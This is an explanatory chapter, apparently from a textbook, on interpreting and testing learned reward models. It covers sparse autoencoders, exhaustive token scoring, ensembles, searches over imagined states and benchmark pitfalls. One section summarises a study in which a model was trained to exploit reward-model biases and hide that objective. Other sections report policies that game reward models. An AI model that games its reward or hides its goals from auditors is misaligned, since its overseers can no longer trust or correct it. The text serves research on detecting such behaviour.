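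Like saliency maps, the plot doesn't show whether that error would change the policy. Equivalence also guarantees only that the two rewards have the same best policy. Shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so training on the displayed reward could still produce a different agent than training on the original.

### Sparse autoencoders

A heat map over the words of an answer gives little information about features such as politeness or agreement with the user, because no single word contains them. Researchers who study language reward models therefore examine the activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes between its input and its score.

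A single activation usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a much larger set:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

The vector $z$ holds the strength of each feature, and TopK sets all but the $K$ strongest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Researchers apply this to a reward model as follows:

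1. Run the reward model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder to make $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$. Since it can use only a few features at a time, each tends to stand for one recognisable thing.
3. Collect the passages where a feature is strongest, and have a person or a language model describe what they share.
4. Subtract the feature's contribution from $x$, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the score changes.

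The first three steps only show when a feature is active. The fourth tests whether it affects the reward.

### What a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded

A 2024 post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to an open reward model built on GPT-J, an early open language model, and trained on Anthropic's public comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features each, and examined the 2,000 pairs of answers whose scores differed most.

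Removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, so the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the features at once from gradients. They then removed only the 300 most promising features, one at a time, to measure their real effects. This took about 100 times less compute.

They used the results to write short test answers:

| Feature | Effect on score | Test |
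|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers | Scored below a joke when the question was about the capital of France |
| Repeated text | Lowers | Exact repeats lost more than paraphrases |
| Web addresses | Lowers | Invented addresses scored below an unrelated fact about Paris |
| "No problem!" after "Thank you" | Raises | Adding both to a correct answer raised its score |
| "You're right" and "I stand corrected" | Raises | Conceding an error raised the score well above that of the plain correct answer |

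The last two features are clearly spurious, since neither pleasantries nor a needless apology makes an answer about France more correct. The effect of conceding an error also appeared with questions about books, mammals and planets.

The features explained only part of each effect. When the researchers removed the five strongest features for web addresses, the penalty shrank but didn't disappear. Other features, for famous names and films, looked important but didn't lead to any successful test answers. The autoencoders were also worse at reconstructing the activations of later layers, which is a problem because those layers are closer to the final score.

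### Would reading the outputs do as well?

A reader of the post objected that one might find the same things without an autoencoder. One could read high-scoring answers, notice that many contain "thank you", add the phrase to other answers and check whether their scores rise. The reader believed that AI companies already work this way and discovered the bias towards length by doing so. The reply was that a handmade edit often changes several things at once. For example, someone who shortens an answer may also remove the final full stop, and the features can reveal that. The post doesn't compare the two approaches.

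Another reader supported the objection by counting strings in the training data. Of the pairs where a web address appeared in only one answer, 940 had it in the rejected answer and 199 in the preferred one. A reward model that penalises addresses is therefore right on about 83% of these pairs, and a simple count would have suggested that the model penalises them. For "I don't know", the split was much closer, with 230 in rejected answers and 165 in preferred ones, so a count is less useful for predicting how the model treats the phrase.

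In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. A complete search is certain to find the highest and lowest scores, but it is feasible only for one-token answers.

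Two reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. The one built on Gemma put words such as "love" and "wonder" at the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code last. It also scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06. Christian and colleagues think reward models learn to penalise words for minority groups because those words appear often in rejected answers. That would be a spurious feature, but they didn't trace it to the training data.

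They also found that common words tend to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive each word is, they still found this in eight of the ten models when the question was about the worst thing ever, but in only two when it was about the best. They suspect the bias comes from the pretrained language models, which assign common words a higher probability.

The models were also compared with people, using a website where over 12,000 visitors had ranked about 7,500 things and ideas by choosing between pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a model and the visitors and 0.55 between two models. One model ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The visitors aren't representative and also had pictures to look at, so their disagreement with the models is only weak evidence of error. The disagreement among the models is stronger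 evidence, because all of them are supposed to represent human preferences.

One-word answers are as unusual for these models as gibberish, and ordinary training may never exploit the errors they expose. A penalty for naming a group of people could matter more, since it may also affect normal sentences. These results show that researchers can find surprising features without looking inside the network, at least when the features are words.

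### Features for cleaning data and computing scores

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, used an autoencoder to find out what a reward model had learned about safety. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and gave each of 16,384 features a score:

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total activation in preferred and rejected answers, and $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features. $C$ keeps rare features from dominating. If $C$ is 400, a feature with totals of 3,000 and 1,000 scores 0.45, while one with totals of 30 and 10 scores 0.05.

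GPT-4o then judged how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32. To test whether these features mattered, they changed the training data and trained new reward models. When they flipped the labels of the few pairs that most strongly favoured safety, accuracy fell sharply on safety questions but hardly changed on chat. Removing the pairs that scored lowest on the safety features improved accuracy on safety.

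The descriptions of features are less certain than this result. The top-ranked feature had a score of 0.59, which should mean it is more active in preferred answers, but GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. The feature may represent the harmful topic, which a polite refusal also mentions. Someone who relied on the description alone could easily get the sign of the feature's effect wrong.

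In these studies, the autoencoder is an addition to a finished reward model and leaves part of the score unexplained. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into the reward model instead. They cut a Llama 3 model off halfway, inserted the encoder of a trained autoencoder at that point, and computed the reward directly from the features:

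$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i$$

Training on ordinary preference data then sets the weights $w_i$ and adjusts the layers before the autoencoder. The 8-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any answer. The score is exactly the sum of the active features' contributions. For example, one feature with a positive weight covers calculations and programming, and another covers ethical considerations such as privacy. The researchers report better results on RewardBench 2 than with conventional reward models.

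A developer can also correct this reward model by changing a feature's weight, which affects only answers in which that feature is active. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues changed the weights of some safety features, scores shifted substantially on the targeted safety data and very little elsewhere.

Although the sum is exact, a positive weight on calculations doesn't show whether the reward model can tell a correct calculation from a wrong one. If it can't, an answer could score higher by including unnecessary calculations. Testing this would require editing answers and comparing their scores, as Michaud and colleagues did with goal blocks.

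### A large share of the score can have little effect

Nadaf found that an exact sum can also be misleading about causes in conventional reward models. Every component in these networks adds its output to a running total, which the final layer turns into the score. One can therefore split the score into one term per component, a method called attribution. Activation patching measures a component's causal effect by replacing its activations for the preferred answer with those for the rejected answer and recomputing the score.

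Nadaf compared the two measures for 64 components in each of two reward models with 8 billion parameters. If attribution identified the components that most affect the score, the two rankings would agree. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. In one example, the last layers had the largest attribution terms, up to 5.6 points, but replacing their activations changed the score very little. Replacing the activations of a component in the first layer changed it by 30 points.

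Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a late component but not for an early one. Large early effects are also unsurprising because replacing the first layer's entire output is close to replacing the answer itself. The correlations come from only three pairs of answers per model, one per category, so they are a reason for caution about attribution but don't measure how often it fails.

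Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts from pairs of contrasting answers and added each direction to the activations. In one of the models, all six raised the score by similar amounts, even though they included confidence and hedging, which ought to have opposite effects. The directions probably shared something else, such as general fluency, and a correction that removed one direction could remove that too.

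### An audit for a hidden objective

A policy can learn about a reward model's errors, and inspecting only the reward model would not reveal this. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained such a policy at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its objective was to do whatever it had learned reward models rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

Researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They trained a language model on synthetic articles and memos that described these biases as real discoveries, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five without being rewarded for it, as well as new biases that it first encountered in a news article in the prompt. A policy that had merely learned the 47 rewarded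 habits would not do this. Further training taught the model to conceal its objective of exploiting reward model biases.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The hours are the time each team took to discover that the model knew about the invented biases:

| Team | Access | Method | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
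| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not succeed | over 14 | over 70 |

Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One feature was also active on the synthetic articles, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data that the team received. Team 3 prefilled the model's answer, writing the opening words for the model to continue. In this opening, the model planned what not to mention, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models.

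Marks and colleagues report two facts that make Team 1's speed weaker evidence for autoencoders than it appears. They had planned a single team with autoencoders and split it only after one member found the articles within 90 minutes. They later ran an ordinary semantic search on the training data, using a small separate language model and the same sentence Team 1 had searched with. One of the synthetic articles ranked 20th, so Team 1 could have found them without looking inside the model.

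The autoencoder succeeded in some cases where semantic search usually failed. A feature for reward model biases was active on a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, even though the recipe didn't mention AI. Two such features were also active on more than 90% of the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn in ordinary conversations. This suggests that the network connected the biases with its own role as an assistant, which no search of the training data could reveal. However, the researchers found this after the game, when they already knew what to look for.

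The audit was also easier than a real one might be, because the training data included articles that explicitly described every bias. Auditors would have no such articles to find if a policy learned about its reward model's errors only from the rewards.

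## Testing a reward model before relying on it

Many people who use a reward model can't inspect its network, and those who can may not know which features to look for. Both groups can still test the model by choosing its inputs, reading its scores and training agents on it. Some of these tests need a simulator, human labels or a lot of computation, and all of them can miss a serious error.

### Training a new policy

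A policy's good behavior is weak evidence that the reward model trained alongside it is reliable. The reward model changed many times during training, and the policy may have learned things from earlier versions that it would not learn from the final one.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues tested for this by measuring the true return of two policies. The first, the sampler, trains alongside the reward model and supplies the clips for comparison. The second, the relearner, is trained from random initialisation on the finished, frozen reward model. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier done the same with Atari games, but did not study why the new policy fails.

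One experiment used HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large joint movements. A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, making errors according to the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each total, they trained ten reward models and five relearners on each model. Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners, so choosing the total by the sampler's return would have selected the reward models least suited to training other agents.

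McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons are the cause. A sampler that trains for 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of the 2,000 comparisons are between two good clips. When the sampler trains for 1 million steps, the clips range from poor to good. A new policy starts with random movements, so a reward model trained mainly on good clips gives it little guidance.

The other experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each learned reward instead of training the relearners by trial and error, so poor exploration can't explain a failure. When the reward model was a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. The samplers had seldom gone outside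 the inner room, so the comparisons hardly constrained the scores there, and some outside squares could score higher than any inside. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' own returns barely changed, so measuring only those would have missed the benefit.

These are simple environments, and in a smaller grid, training the sampler for longer did no harm. The design of the test matters more than the particular causes. Training the new policy takes about as much computation as the original run, and someone has to judge its behaviour. The test reveals errors that attract an agent from the starting positions used. If the reward model underrates a good state, the sampler and the relearner may both avoid it, and the reward model would then pass. A developer who wants to use the reward model to train a larger policy later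 needs the test, but it is unnecessary if they intend to keep the sampler and discard the reward model.

### Disagreement among several models

Averaging five networks helped in the grid because they made different mistakes outside the inner room. One can also use the disagreement itself, by fitting several reward models and lowering the score wherever they differ:

$$r_{\text{pessimistic}} = \bar r - \lambda s$$

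Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the models' scores, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. A harsher rule takes the lowest score. Suppose three models score three ways of spending a 30-step episode in the navigation task, and $\lambda$ is 1:

| Behaviour | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 9.2 |
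| Go to a corner that no recording shows | 30 | 2 | 4 | 12 | −0.8 |
| Stand still at the start | 15 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 14.2 |

The mean ranks the corner above the goal, and the pessimistic score reverses this order, but both rank standing still first. All three models learned from recordings in which agents stood still only at the goal, so their scores for standing still agree, and no value of $\lambda$ would change its rank relative to walking.

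For language, the reward models' scores need an adjustment before they are compared. Under the usual loss, each model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for every prompt, so one of three scores might be the lowest only because of an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

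To measure how much an ensemble helps, researchers pretrained T5 language models from scratch five times, varying only the random seed, and fitted each one to the same preference data five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On Reddit post summarisation, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked different summaries more than half the time.

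On the same task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the unoptimised policy's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same data. The win rate rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared their pretraining and to 90% with five that had different pretraining. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to the best way to combine them.

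Reinforcement learning exposed biases that the ensemble's members shared. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. The members all scored these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

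Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why more members may not help. Suppose each of $J$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two models have an average correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big)$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

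where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If the errors are independent, five models reduce the variance to $0.2\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to $0.6\sigma^2$, and no number of models gets it below $0.5\sigma^2$. If the correlation is 1, the models never disagree and averaging achieves nothing. In one test, four real models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

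They also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every model overrates confident answers by 2 points. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were 2 points better. No calculation on the scores can distinguish these cases, so the evidence has to come from outside the ensemble.

In an experiment with 120 mathematics problems and 32 candidate answers to each, an ensemble of five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average. No pessimistic rule for combining the models' scores was detectably better than taking the mean. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this is a narrow test.

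Ensembles also take a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that need less, which put several output layers on one shared network or average the weights of several reward models into one. Members that share a pretrained network are likely to share more of its errors, judging by the results for different pretraining runs.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

Human labels can supply the outside evidence if people label the right behaviour. ReQueST searches for that behaviour in a learned model of the environment. Reddy and colleagues built a navigation task that shows why clips from the training environment may not be enough. In training, the agent started in the corner near the goal, with a trap in the opposite corner. In the test, it started near the trap. An agent that collected clips in the training environment almost never went near the trap, so its reward model learned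 nothing about it. ReQueST could place an imagined agent anywhere, including near the trap.

ReQueST's first high-scoring queries were far beyond the goal. In the demonstrations, the reward came after moving up and to the right, and the reward model predicted even higher reward for going further in that direction. The simulated user labelled these states as neutral, and later high-scoring queries clustered inside the goal. The same kind of error led the feeding robot to move its spoon behind the patient's head, but here ReQueST corrected it before any agent had trained on the reward model.

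ReQueST also searches for low scores, for disagreement within an ensemble and for novelty, and how much each search helps depends on the task. In the navigation task, the search for disagreement was the only one whose removal made the results worse. In a car racing game, removing the search for low scores did the most harm, because that search had supplied the examples of driving off the road. When the training and test conditions were the same, ordinary clips worked at least as well as imagined ones.

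The method needs a good model of the environment, which is hard to learn for complex scenes. In the navigation task, the researchers wrote the model by hand. In the racing game, unrestricted searches produced clips that people could not have interpreted, so the researchers began each query from a real state and kept the car's movements realistic. They also assume that people can judge the result, but they doubt this holds for long tasks such as managing a transit system.

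### Breaking a correlation on purpose

An auditor who suspects a particular spurious feature can test for it more directly by changing the environment, as Hwang and colleagues did when they swapped the colours of the two cubes, but it is hard to know what to change.

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) trained an agent to test whether the correlations in a model were causal. The model predicted what happens next in a grid game. It was not a reward model, but it could learn a similar mistake. The agent has to eat food to maintain its health, and it can collect keys to open chests. In one map, a key lies close to the food, so the agent usually has a key when it eats. Food also sometimes seems to be on squares that contain none, which makes "food and a key" a better predictor of health than food alone. A model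 fitted to this data wrongly predicts that keys improve health.

The researchers then rewarded the agent for making the model's predictions wrong. A successful agent opens a chest, which uses up the key, and then eats. When the researchers added these episodes to the data, the key no longer helped predict health. On a map where the chest was far away, the correct model emerged in some runs with such interventions and in none without them. When the game placed the items at random, even a randomly moving agent collected enough data.

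This version can't be applied directly to a reward model because it requires measuring the prediction error, and the true reward of a real task usually isn't visible the way health is in the game. Another method from Volodin and colleagues looks easier to adapt. It rewards the agent for making one feature high while keeping a second feature low, where the first supposedly raises the second. For the navigation task, one could train an agent to stand still away from the goal, then ask a person to judge a clip of it. Someone would still have to name the features, as Volodin and colleagues did by hand, and the method stopped finding good interventions on a larger set of features.

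### States whose reward nobody observes

Sometimes nobody can label the states that matter. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, study agents that observe their reward only some of the time. In their example, a robot that waters house plants earns 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. It observes these rewards only while its owner or a sensor is monitoring it, but the unobserved rewards still count.

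Treating an unobserved reward as zero doesn't work. In a version where the robot could give up 0.2 reward to be monitored for one step, an agent that treated unobserved rewards as zero kept choosing to be monitored at every step. An agent with a reward model fitted to the monitored steps learned to water the plants and stopped choosing to be monitored.

In another version, monitoring covered only the left half of the room. The reward model's error was almost the same in both halves, with a ratio of 1.004, and the robot watered plants equally well in both. The network happened to generalise as the designers wanted, but no theory guarantees this, because the data would look identical if watering plants on the right were harmful.

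They then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one reduces the reward by 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The error in the unmonitored half was now over two billion times the error in the monitored half, mostly because the monitored error was close to zero. In a test that used only monitored data, the reward model would have looked almost perfect.

Their remedy is a cautious policy. They fitted 500 reward models to the monitored data, repeatedly drew 10 of them at random, and improved the policy on the average of the worst 5, or on the worst 1. In this experiment, the unmonitored half also contained types of plant that no model had learned about. The robot received each type as three numbers: (1, 1, 0) for an ordinary plant and (0, 1, 1) for a cactus. The table gives the number of times the robot watered each type per episode under the ordinary policy,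 and the cautious policies' rate as a share of it:

| Type | Ordinary policy | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 117% | 116% |
| New type (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | 20% | 19% |
| New type (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 56% | 41% |

The type (1, 0, 0) is the exact opposite of a cactus, which is probably why the ordinary policy watered it so often. The average of 4.01 is very uncertain (95% interval 0.81 to 8.02), but the reduction is clear.

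Caution worked under favourable conditions, though. The monitored half now contained cacti, so the training data showed that some types should not be watered, and the models' predictions could differ on which. If the models had been trained only on ordinary plants, all 500 might have favoured watering a cactus. Caution also makes the robot leave a new plant dry when it needs water, so the method protects against overestimates but misses more rewards.

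### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on a benchmark, a held-out test with a wide range of questions. However, a small gap in accuracy may mean little. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size and found that models with nearly the same accuracy chose different answers.

A high correlation between a reward model's scores and human labels can also mislead. Afrin and Shihab cite Landesberg (2026), who used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, and four candidate answers to each prompt. The overall correlation greatly overstated how useful the scores were for choosing among the four answers, mainly because it reflected differences between prompts.

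Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve scores of 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard question deserve 2 and 3. A reward model gives them 9, 8, 3 and 2. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the correct ones, but it prefers the worse answer to each question. Policy training and best-of-$n$ sampling depend on comparisons within a prompt, so a useful benchmark has to test those comparisons.

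Accuracy on such comparisons can still be a poor guide if the benchmark's answers differ from the policy's, as Bakshi and Bose found with their planner. Lee and colleagues found a more encouraging correlation of 0.83 for robots, but it may mainly reflect the gap between bad reward models and decent ones.

The quality of the trained policy is also hard to measure. Afrin and Shihab compared two judge models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A benchmark might therefore predict policy quality as measured by one judge but not the other. Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward hacking when they used a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models than when they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not learned from those preferences. A reasonable procedure is to use benchmarks to rule out weak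 reward models, then train a policy with each remaining one and have people compare the results.

### An audit of an invented reward

An invented example with three known faults shows how the tests complement one another. An agent has 30 steps in a large grid with two goals, each 20 steps from the start and two squares wide. The true reward is 1 for every step at the green goal and 3 for every step at the blue goal. The recorded agents went only to the green goal, and they stood still only there.

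The reward model has learned to pay half for being at the green goal and half for standing still. It gives nothing extra for the blue goal. Because of a quirk of this particular network, it also gives 10 for one tile in a far corner, 25 steps from the start. The auditor has fitted four more networks to the same recordings from different random initialisations:

| Situation | True reward | Audited model | Other four models | Mean minus standard deviation |
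|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green goal, standing still | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Green goal, moving | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty square, standing still | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty square, moving | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Blue goal, standing still | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5, 1, 0 | −0.2 |
| Corner tile, standing still | 0 | 10 | 0, 1, −1, 0 | −2.0 |

The auditor knows what the task is but can't see the second column, and runs the cheapest tests first:

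1. **Held-out comparisons.** The model ranks every pair correctly. The recordings contain only the first and fourth situations, so this test finds none of the faults.
2. **Staged scenes.** The auditor places the agent at the green goal and on an empty square, moving and still. The scores show that standing still earns 0.5 wherever the agent is, which exposes the spurious feature. The auditor then stages the blue goal because the task description mentions it. It scores no higher than an empty square, so its reward is missing. Nothing suggests staging the corner tile.
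3. **Ensemble disagreement.** The auditor scores every square with all five models. They disagree most about the corner tile, and the pessimistic score removes its appeal. They also disagree about the blue goal, which is a useful warning, but here the pessimistic score makes the fault worse by putting the best place in the grid below an empty square. They agree completely about standing still.
4. **Imagined states.** A search for the highest score returns the corner tile, and a person labels it 0. A search for disagreement leads first to the tile and, after relabelling, to the blue goal, which the person labels 3. Standing still on an empty square has neither an extreme score nor a disputed one, so only the search for novelty might turn it up.
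5. **Retraining.** A new agent can earn 15 by standing still at the start and 10 by walking to the green goal. It soon learns to stand still, and anyone watching can tell that something is wrong. It could earn 50 at the corner tile, but an agent that explores at random is unlikely to get there. If the auditor calculates the best policy instead, as McKinney and colleagues did in their grid, the agent goes straight to the tile and the preference for standing still stays hidden. Neither agent goes to the blue goal.

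If a learning agent started much closer to the green goal, it would probably walk there, and retraining would also fail to reveal the spurious feature.

The auditor can add the new labels and refit the model, but the refitted model may overrate some other tile. The auditor therefore has to repeat the searches and the retraining. The staged scenes are now training data, so the auditor also needs new ones to test the refitted model.
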